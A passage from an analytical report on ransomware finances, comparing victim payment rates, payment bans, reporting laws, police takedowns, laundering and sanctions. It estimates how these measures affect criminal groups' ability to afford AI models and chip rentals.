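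Chainalysis can see payments on the ledger, but it can't see attacks. For those it uses counts of the victims that groups name on their leak sites. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* gives no formula, but the simplest version would be:

**Payment rate = ransoms traced ÷ victims claimed on leak sites**

*Ransomware Attacks Rose 50% in 2025 According to Chainalysis Report* puts the number of claimed attacks that year at nearly 8,000. By this formula, a payment rate of 28.8% means about 2,300 payments, averaging $356,000 each.

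The payment rate falls when claims rise, even if just as many victims pay. The 50% rise in claims alone would have cut the rate from 63.8% to 42.5%. The rest of the fall implies about a third fewer payments. The total amount paid, according to Chainalysis, fell by only 8%, so the average ransom must have risen by about 36%.

Leak sites also give an unreliable count of victims. If a fifth of the 2025 claims were false or repeated, the true rate would be 36%. But a group has little reason to name a victim who pays quickly, which causes an error in the other direction. Such victims add to the payments but not to the claims, so the formula could in principle give a rate above 100%. The 78.9% rate for 2022 is therefore hard to take literally.

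Sophos surveyed victims and found that 48% of those with encrypted data paid, close to the four-year average of roughly 50%. But attackers encrypted data in only 56% of attacks, so the encrypted victims who paid were about 27% of all victims. The same calculation gives about 25% for the previous year. Sophos's surveys and Chainalysis's ledger give fairly similar current payment rates, but the surveys show no sign that the rate has collapsed.

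| Source | Whom it covers | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, 2025 | Apparently, traced payments against leak-site claims | 28.8% |
| Sophos, 2026 | Victims with encrypted data | 48% |
| Sophos, 2026, recalculated | All victims, counting only payers with encrypted data | 27% |
| Coveware, second quarter of 2026 | Victims of data theft alone | 15% |
| Home Office, 2025 | British victims, as an assumption | 11% to 33% |

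The last row comes from *Ransomware consultation options assessment* (2025), in which the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, worked out the costs of several possible laws. The 33% is the share of victims who engaged with the criminals, whether or not they paid. The ministry used the midpoint, 22%, as its central figure.

Between a quarter and a third of victims probably pay. Coveware's figures are also near their historic lows, so the rate has very likely fallen, but by less than Chainalysis's series implies.

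### Why the rate fell, and how attackers made up for it

Chainalysis credits better responses to attacks and closer attention from regulators with reducing payments. Experts who spoke to The Record added that companies have learned that criminals often keep the data they promised to delete, and that victims who pay are more likely to be attacked again.

Victims are also using backups more often. Sophos found that 66% of those with encrypted data used them to recover, up 12 percentage points in a year. Since 48% paid, at least 14% must have done both. Some of them may have paid to keep stolen files private, since backups don't prevent leaks.

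Attackers have adapted to the falling payment rate. Arete told Chainalysis that some groups now contact their victims' employees and customers, while others analyse stolen files to make more specific threats. The falling rate therefore strengthens a ransomware group's best reason to host its own AI, which is to sort stolen data.

A lower payment rate also doesn't guarantee lower revenue. Between 2022 and 2025, the payment rate Chainalysis reports fell by nearly two-thirds, but its revenue total rose from $567 million to $820 million. The 2022 total was unusually low, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* notes that the 2025 total was still somewhat below those of 2020 and 2021. Even so, attackers offset much of the fall in the payment rate by attacking more organisations and collecting larger ransoms from those who paid.

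### Payment bans

On 3 December 2026 the British government announced that it would ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms. The ban would cover schools, councils, hospitals, power stations and transport hubs. It is not yet law, but the government will put it into the National Security Bill, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). The government has not yet settled the start date or the penalties, according to TrustList's *UK to ban ransomware payments by public bodies and infrastructure firms*.

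The UK government consulted on its ransomware proposals for 12 weeks in early 2025, according to its *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025). The consultation drew 273 responses, and a majority backed the targeted ban, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. A ban on all payments had much less support. The Home Office found broad agreement among the organisations it spoke to that paying is sometimes a victim's best option.

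The Home Office's central estimates imply 30 attacks a year on infrastructure operators and 86 on public bodies. If 22% of these victims paid, there would be about 26 payments a year. At $497,000 each, the average per incident in FinCEN's data for 2024, the ban would stop roughly $13 million in payments a year, or 1.6% of the ransoms that Chainalysis traced in 2025.

The real figure could be lower, because Britain already forbids the use of central government funds for ransoms, and the Home Office assumes that public bodies don't pay. It could also be higher, because the Home Office assumed that infrastructure operators, which make up 1% of private organisations, suffer 1% of the attacks. If they suffered ten times as many, the ban would stop about $42 million in payments, or 5%. British ransoms may also be above average, since Sophos found that Britain had the highest median demand of any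 country, at $2.5 million.

Some US states already ban public bodies from paying ransoms. North Carolina's 2021 law also forbids state agencies and local governments to communicate with the attackers. Florida's 2022 law covers state agencies, counties and municipalities. These bans apply to the sector most likely to pay in Sophos's survey of 17 countries, where 72% of local and state government organisations paid, compared with 32% of retailers.

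A bill proposed in Congress would block large ransomware payments by financial institutions, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN analysis shows scope of ransomware problem* (2025). The versions introduced in the House in 2021 and 2024 capped payments at $100,000 unless the authorities gave permission, and neither became law. Any bill still pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

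A $100,000 limit would affect most of the money if it applied to every company. The median payment reported to FinCEN was $124,097 in 2022, $175,000 in 2023 and $155,257 in 2024, so more than half of the payments were over the limit each year. But the bill covered only part of the financial sector.

| Measure | Where | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban for public bodies and critical infrastructure | Britain | Announced, not yet law |
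| Ban for state and local government | North Carolina and Florida | In force |
| Limit on large payments by financial institutions | United States | Bills of 2021 and 2024 failed |
| Duty to report attacks | Britain, medium and large organisations | Announced, not yet law |
| Duty to report payments | Australia | In force since May 2025 |
| Police complaint as a condition of insurance cover | France | In force since 2023 |

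### Compulsory reporting

Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 leaves ransom payments legal but requires businesses with a yearly turnover above A$3 million to report them within 72 hours. A 2022 US law gives critical infrastructure companies 24 hours to report a ransom payment, but the duty depended on detailed rules that CISA pushed back to 2026.

Britain plans to make medium and large organisations report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it, and again after 28 days. This requires less than the government's earlier proposals, according to *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026). The government originally wanted every victim to report, and to get a licence before paying. A later version would have required victims to tell officials that they intended to pay, so that the government could block payments that broke sanctions. Under the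 new plan, victims would disclose a payment only after making it.

The check before payment was the reporting proposal most likely to reduce ransomware revenue. The Home Office thought it could push victims to look harder at their backups and discourage payments to suppress stolen data. It was also the most expensive option, at £18.3 million over ten years compared with £2.1 million for the targeted ban. The Home Office thought reporting without such a check would not substantially change the situation.

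Reports would still help investigators and improve the statistics. More than 300 businesses voluntarily reported ransomware in the past year, about a tenth of the roughly 3,000 attacks on private organisations that the Home Office's central estimate implies. If most medium and large victims reported, officials could calculate a payment rate for Britain without relying on criminals' leak sites.

### Insurance, backups and free decryption

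Insurers make paying cheaper for victims when they reimburse ransoms. They can discourage payment by refusing to cover ransoms or by selling policies only to companies with tested backups. Governments have mostly left this choice to the insurers. France lets them pay out for a cyberattack only if the victim files a police complaint within 72 hours, which gets the attack reported but doesn't stop the ransom. In 2023, 40 members of the international Counter Ransomware Initiative and eight insurance bodies backed a nonbinding statement that institutions under their national governments should not pay ransoms.

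Insurers may have less reason to fund ransoms than they once did. The Home Office cites industry research from 2023 in which victims who paid had average costs of $5.06 million, against $5.17 million for those who didn't. These costs exclude the ransom, so a victim whose ransom exceeded the $110,000 difference typically lost money overall. A year earlier the difference was $630,000. But victims who pay may have worse backups, in which case refusing would have cost them more than these averages suggest.

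Better backups don't require a new law, but they cost money. According to Sophos, 34% of organisations with 100 to 250 employees stopped an attack before encryption or extortion, compared with 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000. The British plan includes £90 million for small and medium-sized businesses.

Free decryption tools remove the need to pay for a key. They depend on the criminals making a mistake, such as the flaw in the VolkLocker ransomware that let some victims recover their files, or on police seizing the keys. They don't help when criminals threaten to publish stolen data, so they become less useful as more groups switch to stealing data without encrypting it.

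### Would a ban stop attacks?

Governments hope that criminals will leave alone victims who can't pay. An affiliate can be expected to go on attacking as long as the average return covers the cost, which gives a minimum payment rate:

**Break-even payment rate = cost per attack ÷ (ransom × share kept after cash-out)**

The ordinary affiliate in the earlier budget spends about $1,400 per attack and keeps about $48,000 of a $190,000 ransom. That affiliate breaks even if 3% of victims pay, or 6% if the affiliate's time is valued at what Conti paid its staff. The current payment rate is several times higher. With a ransom of $59,556, Chainalysis's median for 2025, the break-even rate including time is 19%. Affiliates who attack small companies are therefore much closer to giving up than those who attack larger ones.

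Britain's targeted ban would barely change how often victims pay. Public bodies and infrastructure operators make up about 4% of the British organisations attacked each year, according to Home Office figures. If they all stopped paying, the payment rate across Britain would fall from 22% to about 21%.

Criminals would have to avoid the organisations banned from paying, and they may not know which ones those are. Martin reports that the government will tell infrastructure operators that the ban covers them but won't publish a list. A government spokesperson didn't respond when asked how the ban would deter attackers who don't know whom it covers. But schools and hospitals are easy to recognise. Attackers often break into many networks before choosing whom to extort, so they could skip a British hospital at that point.

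Marsh, an insurance broker, also doubts that the ban would deter criminals, because many attacks are opportunistic. The Home Office uses the same fact to argue that the ban is unlikely to push attacks onto other parts of the economy. But criminals who don't choose victims by sector won't avoid the banned sectors either, so the ban probably can't both deter attacks on hospitals and leave other organisations' risk unchanged.

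Existing bans haven't shown whether forbidding payment reduces attacks. Britain's rule on central government funds didn't protect the British Library in 2023 or a Scottish health board in 2024, and criminals published stolen data from both. There might have been more such attacks without the rule. An expert named Brown told Raconteur in early 2025 that there were reports of stronger security affecting attacks, but none of payment bans doing so. A proper test would compare public bodies in North Carolina and Florida with those in similar states before and after the bans. It would need a reliable count of attacks and payments, which the reporting laws are supposed to provide.

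### Secret payments, hospitals and other countries

If ransom payments were illegal, a company facing ruin might still pay in secret, and the criminals could then threaten to expose the payment. The Home Office replies that most reputable cryptocurrency brokers would refuse to handle such payments. This is a good answer for large ransoms, because few companies can buy a million dollars' worth of bitcoin within days without a broker. Small ransoms are easier to hide, but they bring in less than half of the money.

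A stronger objection to a ban is that it could harm public services. After the 2024 attack on Synnovis, which runs laboratory tests for hospitals, two London hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. A ban would stop a hospital from paying even when that would restore its systems sooner. Supporters can answer that paying doesn't guarantee a quick recovery and that British public bodies rarely pay now.

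The Home Office accepts that recovery would cost more under a ban, at least until attackers learned that the banned organisations don't pay. But it left this out of its £2.1 million estimate of the ban's cost, which is almost entirely for enforcement staff and computer systems. With the main cost missing, it means little that preventing one attack like the one on Redcar and Cleveland council in 2020, which the council thinks cost it about £8.7 million, would cover the estimate four times over. The ministry also put no money value on the benefits, because it couldn't predict how criminals would react.

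Private companies have more to lose from a complete ban on ransom payments. The logistics company KNP became insolvent in 2023, with the loss of more than 700 jobs, and blamed a ransomware attack. If a ban caused a few more failures like that, it would probably soon lose political support.

Attackers might also move to other countries. The Home Office counts that as a gain, since it would reduce the harm to Britain. But ransomware groups can fund AI with a ransom from Canada as easily as with one from Britain, so their budgets would shrink only if total ransom payments fell worldwide.

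### What a ban would do to a group's budget

The table applies three possible cuts to the budgets of the top and average operators. The 5% cut is the generous estimate for Britain's plan. A complete ban on ransom payments in the United States could cut budgets by about 30%, assuming that American victims pay 43% of the world's ransoms, in line with their share of claimed attacks, and that seven in ten of them obey the ban. A 60% cut would require similar bans in most rich countries.

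| Ransoms removed | Top operator's surplus (whole profit) | What changes | Average operator's surplus (whole profit) | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8.6 million ($17 million) | – | $570,000 ($1.1 million) | – |
| 5% | $8 million ($16 million) | Nothing | $530,000 ($1.05 million) | Almost nothing |
| 30% | $5.2 million ($10.5 million) | The dearest professional projects become a strain | $320,000 ($640,000) | Most self-hosting becomes a strain |
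| 60% | $1.9 million ($3.8 million) | Nearly all professional projects are out of reach | $76,000 ($153,000) | Self-hosting and the small team are out of reach |

A top operator could still host a model after losing 60% of its ransoms. The average operator could no longer do so after a fall of about 55%, but could still pay one person to specialise a small model for a narrow task. Renting access to a model would remain cheap for everyone, including the ordinary affiliate, who would have about $29,000 a year to invest after a 60% fall in ransoms.

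The many groups below the average are more fragile. An operator that takes 20% of $3.3 million in ransoms would lose money if ransoms fell by 11%, unless it laid people off. A complete American ban on ransom payments could put quite a few of these groups out of business, though their affiliates could join larger services.

These figures assume that groups don't respond. They could win back some of the lost income by attacking more organisations or demanding more from victims who can still pay, as they seem to have done since 2022. Open-weight models are also getting cheaper to run, so in two years the average operator could probably pay for the chips to host a model as good as today's, even after losing 60% of its ransoms.

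A large enough cut in ransom payments would still delay criminal groups' own offensive AI, especially specialised models, because wages make up more of their cost. It would also give groups a stronger motive to try AI, if Lyne and MacColl are right that criminals innovate when their income dries up. The groups most likely to act on that motive are the top operators, who would have lost a good part of their income but could still afford to host a model.

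## Disrupting groups and blocking their proceeds

Police can cut a single group's income by more than a payment ban can. LockBit's ransoms fell by about 90% after the takedown of February 2024, whereas bans in most rich countries might cut ransoms by 60%. But a takedown mostly affects the group it targets, and measures against launderers and hosting companies have had little visible effect on any group's income.

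### LockBit before and after

On 20 February 2024, police from several countries took over LockBit's leak site, seized 34 servers and about 1,000 decryption keys, and arrested two affiliates. In May they named LockBit's administrator as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, and the US government offered $10 million for his capture.

LockBit relaunched its service that December, and a leaked database covers the next 132 days. Gray, Manatova and colleagues matched the database to the Bitcoin ledger in *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*. Eighteen victims paid a total of $2.46 million, of which the operator received $466,000.

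At that rate, LockBit would have collected $6.8 million a year, 92% less than the $84 million a year in FinCEN's data. Even that rate depended on luck, because a single ransom of $2.1 million made up 86% of the money collected. The other 17 victims paid about $21,000 each. If LockBit had an average group's running costs, its operator would have had roughly $300,000 a year to invest, compared with $8.6 million for a top operator.

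LockBit's administrator called the leaked system an insignificant part of the business, so the group may have had other income. But its recruitment terms also suggest decline. LockBit once asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin, and by late 2024 it was letting them in for $777.

The study also reports that LockBit's payment rate fell from 54% to 11.5%, but the 54% is doubtful. It comes from British police figures that the researchers read as 80 paying victims out of 148 attacks over two years. But LockBit named 1,876 victims on its leak site in that period, and FinCEN's data alone contain 353 LockBit incidents. The police figures probably count affiliates, not victims. A fairer comparison is the share of affiliates who received any ransom, which fell from 41% to 13%, although the later affiliates had only about four months to collect one.

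The average number of monthly LockBit attacks in Britain also fell after the takedown, by 73%, according to Dark Reading's *How Law Enforcement's Ransomware Strategies Are Evolving*.

### How other groups responded

In *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues studied 29 actions against ransomware groups up to 4 March 2024. Twelve came after the group had already stopped or changed its name. Of the 17 groups still active, seven stopped, eight continued and two changed their names.

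Taking down the leak site worked best. Groups stopped after five of the eight actions that included a takedown, but after only two of the other nine, which relied on arrests, sanctions, frozen money or free decryption tools.

These numbers are small, and some groups would have stopped anyway, since the average ransomware strain in 2022 lasted only 70 days. But the study may also understate the effect of takedowns. Its data end two weeks after the LockBit operation, so LockBit counts as a group that continued. BlackCat also counts as continuing. It listed 64 more victims after the December 2023 police operation, the last on the final day of the data.

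Police later took down the organisations behind five of the seven biggest earners in FinCEN's data: BlackCat, LockBit, Hive, Royal and BlackSuit. LockBit lasted the longest, about four and a half years. A top operator would need its entire profit for more than five years to pay for even the smaller new model, so the threat of a takedown is a serious obstacle to training from scratch. The threat matters much less for self-hosting, since renting a server for a month costs $40,000.

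The people behind a group often carry on after its takedown. BlackSuit had reportedly begun to rename itself Chaos within weeks of the July 2025 operation against it (Flores Bustamante, 2025, *Law Enforcement Strikes BlackSuit (Royal) Ransomware, Seizing Funds and Infrastructure*). Most top administrators live in Russia or in other places where US and European police can't arrest them. Russian police made several high-profile arrests after Operation Endgame, an international campaign against the suppliers of ransomware groups. Recorded Future (2025) sees these arrests as a departure from Russia's habit of leaving its cybercriminals alone, but also reports that senior figures kept ties to the intelligence services.

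### Did the takedowns cut total payments?

FinCEN notes that reported payments fell from about $1.1 billion in 2023 to $734 million in 2024 after police operations against BlackCat and LockBit, but it does not claim that the operations caused the fall. The Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026) describes the fall as "potentially due" to police action.

BlackCat and LockBit were big enough to explain most of the fall. If BlackCat received all of its $395 million in the two years before police struck, it took about $198 million a year. By the same reasoning, LockBit took about $116 million a year. Their combined $314 million a year equals 86% of the $366 million drop.

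The pattern of payments also fits. The number of incidents fell by only 2% and the median payment by 11%, but the average payment per incident fell by about a third, from $728,000 to $497,000. Very large ransoms had become rarer, and BlackCat had specialised in them, with an average of $1.1 million per incident.

But the 86% figure is right only if the two groups' affiliates earned nothing elsewhere in 2024. RansomHub, a service that launched that February, took in many of those affiliates and became the year's most active group by number of victims, according to Coinspeaker's *Ransomware Extortion Falls 35% in 2024 Crackdowns and Resistance Rise*.

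Another explanation for the fall is that 2023 was an exceptional year. Payments that year were 77% higher than in 2022, which implies a 2022 total of roughly $620 million. The 2024 total was still higher than in 2022, when BlackCat and LockBit were both active.

The other reason payments fell is that more victims refused to pay. The number of attacks stayed steady in 2024, according to Campus Technology's *Attackers Change Tactics as Ransomware Payoffs Decline* (2025). In Chainalysis's data, the payment rate fell by about an eighth and total payments fell by about a quarter. On those figures, refusals account for roughly two-fifths of the fall in total payments. The takedowns probably caused some of the refusals, since police had shown that LockBit kept the data of victims who paid.

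A reasonable guess is that the two operations caused about half of the drop that FinCEN recorded, or $180 million a year.

Takedowns did not reduce attacks for long. Computer Weekly reports that the security company Secureworks saw a slowdown after LockBit's takedown, but that leak sites listed 61% more victims in the following December and January than a year earlier. Claimed attacks rose by 50% in 2025. Coker (2026), in *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*, reports that the third quarter of 2026 was the busiest on record, with 2,627 claimed attacks counted by the research site Comparitech.

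Attacks also recover quickly after takedowns in other criminal markets. In December 2022, police closed dozens of websites that sold attacks to knock other sites offline, and such attacks fell by 20% to 40% worldwide. According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, they returned to normal in about six weeks, and a second wave of closures had almost no effect.

Attacks reached new highs, but ransom payments stayed about a quarter below their 2023 level. Victims' growing reluctance to pay explains this better than takedowns alone, because affiliates had plenty of time to join other groups.

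### Operation Endgame and the actions of 2026

Operation Endgame began in 2024 and targets loaders and other tools that give attackers a way into networks. In May 2025 police seized servers and made arrests over several malware families. These actions do not appear to have made access scarce. Darkweb IQ counted 725 private offers from access brokers in May and 1,127 in June. Offers fell to 460 by November, but the average price of access in early 2026 was far lower than three years before.

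Police acted more often in 2026:

| Date | Target | What the authorities did |
|---|---|---|
| January | RAMP, a Russian-language criminal forum | Seized it, with registration data and access logs |
| June | AudiA6, a laundering service | Arrested two alleged administrators and seized more than 30 servers |
| June | SocGholish, Amadey and StealC malware | Recovered 27 million stolen logins and froze money |
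| Around 1 October | KillSec, a ransomware group | Arrested several suspects |
| November | CastleRAT, Gootloader and StealC malware | Seized 235 servers and 257 domains |

*27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covers the June malware operation. Police targeted StealC again in November, dismantling another 102 of its servers (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). Either StealC's operators had rebuilt within five months or police had missed part of the network.

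A single supplier may account for little money. US prosecutors tie Gootloader to ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims and to losses of about $28.8 million since 2018, or under $4 million a year. Losing a supplier can still hurt a group that depends on it, as when Black Basta needed a year to replace Qakbot.

KillSec was responsible for almost 1,000 attacks, and investigators identified a 16-year-old as its main operator, according to Eurojust's *Teenagers suspected of leading ransomware group arrested during international operation*. Muncaster (2026) also reports the arrests in *Police Target KillSec Ransomware Group with Arrests and Seizures*. The groups whose members police can arrest probably don't have enough money to specialise a large model.

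### Blocking cash-out

No company controls Bitcoin, so nobody can freeze coins on the ledger. Police can take them only if they obtain the private key needed to spend them or if a company holding the coins hands them over. Governments therefore concentrate on the businesses that criminals use to turn ransoms into ordinary money.

Sanctions on an exchange bar Americans from dealing with it, and foreign firms that keep dealing with it risk sanctions themselves. The US Treasury sanctioned Garantex, a Russian exchange, in 2022. Garantex kept operating for nearly three years, until police seized its servers in March 2025. Its customers then moved to a successor, Grinex, which the Treasury sanctioned that August.

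Pressure on mixers, which combine many customers' coins to hide where each came from, may have changed criminals' habits. Ransomware groups' use of mixers fell by 37% in 2025, according to TRM Labs' *New Disruption Opportunities in the Evolving Ransomware Ecosystem*, while their use of bridges, which move money between different cryptocurrencies' ledgers, rose by 66%. TRM Labs considers bridges easier to trace than criminals believe, though it sells tracing software and so has an interest in that conclusion. The change suggests that sanctions shift laundering to other methods more than they stop it.

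A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency that a company keeps at a fixed value, usually one dollar, and the company can block any address from spending it. Tether, the largest issuer, froze about $28 million held at Garantex during the 2025 operation. But victims rarely pay in stablecoins. Only one of the 3,551 payments for which FinCEN lists a currency was in Tether's stablecoin. A freeze therefore works only if the group later converts its bitcoins to stablecoins and leaves them where the issuer can find them.

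The AudiA6 crypto laundering pipeline used thousands of exchange accounts opened with stolen or purchased identities. Police suspect it of laundering more than €336 million between 2022 and 2025, according to a Europol announcement that FDIC OIG republished as *Ransomware gangs cut off from EUR 336 million ‘AudiA6’ crypto laundering pipeline* (2026). That is $389 million, or about 11% of the ransoms Chainalysis traced in those years. AudiA6 also laundered stolen cryptocurrency, so its share of the ransoms was smaller.

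The service charged 3% to 10% and returned the money within about an hour. Cashing out has therefore been cheap, so the 15% loss in the earlier budgets may be too high. Groups that used AudiA6 also have other ways to launder money. Criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, $16.1 billion of it through Chinese-language networks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). Ransoms are about 1% of the $82 billion, so launderers would stay in business without them.

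Cash-out losses would have to be far higher to keep a top group from buying AI. A top operator's surplus would cover the cheapest professional project to specialise a model unless the loss passed 52%. It would cover self-hosting, even at the top of its price range, unless the loss reached 76%.

### What police have recovered

| Case | Money frozen or seized | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
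| BlackSuit, July 2025 | About $1 million | More than $370 million in ransoms | 0.3% |
| AudiA6, June 2026 | About $900,000 | $389 million laundered | 0.2% |
| Alleged Scattered Spider member, July 2024 | About $36 million | At least $115 million in ransoms | 31% |

The dollar figures for AudiA6 come from Palmer (2026), *Ransomware Crypto Laundering Platform Taken Out by FBI and Europol*. They don't include the more than 80 vehicles and several properties that police seized in Georgia.

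The three cases add up to about $38 million, or 2% of the $1.7 billion in ransoms that Chainalysis traced for 2024 and 2025. The list is incomplete, but the total would have to be many times larger to change what the average group can afford.

Flores Bustamante argues that each recovery makes it harder for criminals to reinvest. That's true of the Scattered Spider case, but losing 0.3% of past income seems unlikely to change a group's plans. Seizures matter most for projects that require saving, because a group that holds a large sum for years while police look for it has more to lose than one that spends its money as it comes in.

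### Sanctions on hosting companies

In 2025 the US sanctioned three Russian companies that rent servers to criminals: Zservers in February, Aeza in July and Media Land later in the year. LockBit was among Zservers' customers. Sanctions can cut a host off from Western banks and the network companies that connect it to the internet. Police have also pursued the people who run such companies, and courts have sent several to prison, according to The Record.

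These measures raised criminals' costs by an unknown amount. *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* acknowledges that they didn't drastically reduce attacks. TRM Labs found that payments to criminal service providers, including hosts and access brokers, more than doubled between the first and third quarters of 2025, then slipped in the fourth. The increase could reflect higher prices, more customers, or both.

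Hosts have also found ways around sanctions. In November 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Hypercore, which it described as a front company for Aeza.

Hosting is probably too small an expense for a price increase to matter much to a top group. If it made up a quarter of the $2.3 million a year that Conti reimbursed for tools and outside services, doubling the price would cost the group about $575,000 a year. The members would bear half of that through lower profits, so a top operator would have about $300,000 less to invest.

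### Many small groups in place of a few large ones

The ransomware market has split up since the big takedowns. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2025) reports that eight well-known groups, including RansomHub and LockBit, had stopped naming new victims by mid-2025, for various reasons. TRM Labs identified 93 new variants that year, nearly twice as many as in 2024. By July 2026, more than one new group was appearing every week, according to a study by the security company Black Kite (Palmer, 2026, *A New Ransomware Threat Actor Emerges Every Week, Warns Report*). In the third quarter, the ten largest groups accounted for less than half of claimed victims, a record low (Davison, 2026, *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3*).

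When ransomware groups split up, the average group is less likely to afford a costly AI project. If the $850 million that TRM Labs counted for 2025 were divided evenly among the 161 variants it tracks, each would bring in $5.3 million and leave its operator about $200,000 to invest, just short of the cost of the cheapest self-hosting.

Although attacks have spread out, TRM Labs found that payments stayed concentrated in a few established groups. Akira received about $150 million in 2025, or 18% of the total, compared with BlackCat's 19% of FinCEN's total for 2022 to 2024. If Akira's operator took a 20% share, it would get $30 million, or $25.5 million after a 15% cash-out loss. If it had the same $5 million running costs as the top group in the earlier budget and gave half of its profit to members, it would have a surplus of about $10 million, more than that group had. The new groups earn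 very little. TRM Labs counted 53 variants in its bands between $1,000 and $100,000, and if those bands are yearly totals, the variants collected less than $4 million together.

The victim counts may also exaggerate the change. *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Palmer, 2026) reports that The Gentlemen and Qilin dominated attacks in the third quarter of 2026, so a low share for the top ten doesn't mean every group is small.

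When a group splits up, its know-how probably spreads. Cisco Talos points out that affiliates take their skills and tools from one group to the next, and TRM Labs found that money from four ransomware groups was laundered through the same set of nearly 200 addresses. Code spreads too. After someone leaked Conti's source code, LockBit used it to build a version of its own ransomware. When LockBit's builder leaked in 2022, criminals outside its affiliate programme began using it.

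An AI model would spread in the same way. If a group specialised a model and then broke up, every member with access to the weights could leave with a complete copy, whereas only one person could leave with the money. A takedown that scattered such a group could therefore leave several groups with its AI. No group is known to have specialised a model, but the risk is a good reason for police to seize the servers that hold a group's model at the same time as its leak site.

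### Which measures cut a top group's surplus most

The table ranks the measures by how much each could reduce a top operator's yearly surplus of $8.6 million. When a measure raises costs, the surplus falls by only half of the increase, because the members take half of the profit and so bear half of the added cost.

| Measure | Effect on the surplus | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Taking down the group | Leaves about $300,000, going by LockBit | Strong for LockBit, moderate for other groups |
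| Seizing its savings | Takes about $1 million in a typical case, but $36 million in one | Strong on the sums, weak on whether groups change their plans |
| Blocking cash-out | Cuts it by about $2 million if the loss doubles to 30% | Weak, because nobody has shown that the loss rose |
| Closing down malware suppliers | Cuts it by about $1.2 million if the $2.3 million cost of tools and services doubles | Weak, because access stayed plentiful after Endgame |
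| Sanctioning hosts | Cuts it by about $300,000 if hosting costs double | Very weak, because nobody has published the cost increase |

Chainalysis and TRM Labs both favour going after the suppliers that many groups share. Corsin Camichel, who founded the leak-site tracker eCrime.ch, told Chainalysis that disrupting one group no longer guarantees much effect on the whole market. This is probably true of the number of attacks, but the effect on budgets depends on the size of the group. If all running costs doubled, an average operator's surplus would fall by 44%, but a top operator's by only 29%. Pressure on suppliers is therefore the better way to keep small groups poor, and takedowns work better against the few groups that could pay for a professional project.

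Meurs and colleagues recommend frequent small actions over rare large ones. Their data only modestly support this, because the actions that most often ended a group were takedowns, several of them large international operations. But a group that expects police to interrupt it every few months would find it harder to keep a skilled team together for a year, as the professional project requires.

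## Restricting the AI and computing power that groups can buy

Cutting ransom payments does little to keep cheap AI away from criminals. With 60% less ransom income, an ordinary affiliate could still pay for a year of rented access, and a top operator could still host a model. At these prices, a group's access depends more on whether anyone will sell it an account or a server, and on whether a good free model is available to download.

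| Measure | Renting access | Self-hosting | Specialising | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on people who rent chips | No effect | Slightly dearer | Slightly dearer for small projects, harder for large ones | Much harder |
| US chip rule of November 2026 | No effect | Slower, if new open models come out less often | Slower, for the same reason | Much harder |
| Closing criminals' accounts | Dearer | No effect | Slower, if the group is copying a closed model | No effect |
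| Limited release of the strongest models | Slower | No direct effect | Slower, if the group is copying a closed model | No effect |
| Withholding open weights | Little effect | Slower | Slower | No effect |

### Checking who rents chips

Banks must verify who their customers are under know-your-customer (KYC) rules. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department (2024) proposed similar rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. A March 2025 copy of *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, lists the proposal as not enacted.

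Lawmakers were still asking for such checks in January 2026. That month, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), proposed giving the department 180 days to write the rules. The bill is mainly about "specified foreign entities", a term from US tax law, that train AI in American data centres, rather than criminals, though it would also ban those entities from using the computers for cyberattacks. The US appears to have no general requirement to identify people who rent AI chips.

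Other proposals would check only large customers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes checks above a set amount of computing power (2025), which the biggest cloud companies would carry out. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how a cloud company could work out each customer's total for an audit:

**Operations = peak speed × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips**

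At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, eight H100s running all year would do about 10²³ operations, or 1% of the total for the smaller new model. A threshold for large training runs would therefore not cover a group that hosts a model, and one low enough to do so would also cover every ordinary business that runs a chatbot on a single server.

A professional project to specialise a model is easier to notice, because its $2.4 million of computing would rent about 1,100 H100s for a month. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a customer turned away by one company can spread its computing across several companies or countries. That's easy when hosting a model but much harder when training a large one, because the training chips have to exchange results constantly.

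Some small rental services take cryptocurrency and don't ask for identity documents, and one advertises this to customers who want to avoid identity checks. On networks that pool many owners' chips, it can also be unclear who would act on a complaint. *Ratio1* (2025) contrasts these networks with Amazon's cloud service, which can suspend an account, although the paper promotes a rival network. These gaps in oversight matter most for small models, which can run on one gaming graphics card. Checks on rentals would not affect a group that buys its own card, as a member of The Gentlemen had done.

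#### Evasion, cost and privacy

Criminals can also pass a check with someone else's identity, as the launderers behind AudiA6 did at cryptocurrency exchanges. A thief who takes over a company's cloud account avoids the check because the company has already passed it.

Supporters of restrictions can reply that evading them costs money and creates evidence. The evidence is probably more useful than the added cost. Rent for eight H100s would have to rise to more than two and a half times its present level before the cheapest self-hosting cost more than the average operator's surplus, and a false identity is unlikely to add that much. But police can follow a rental contract and a payment record, and a model running in a gang member's flat leaves no such trail.

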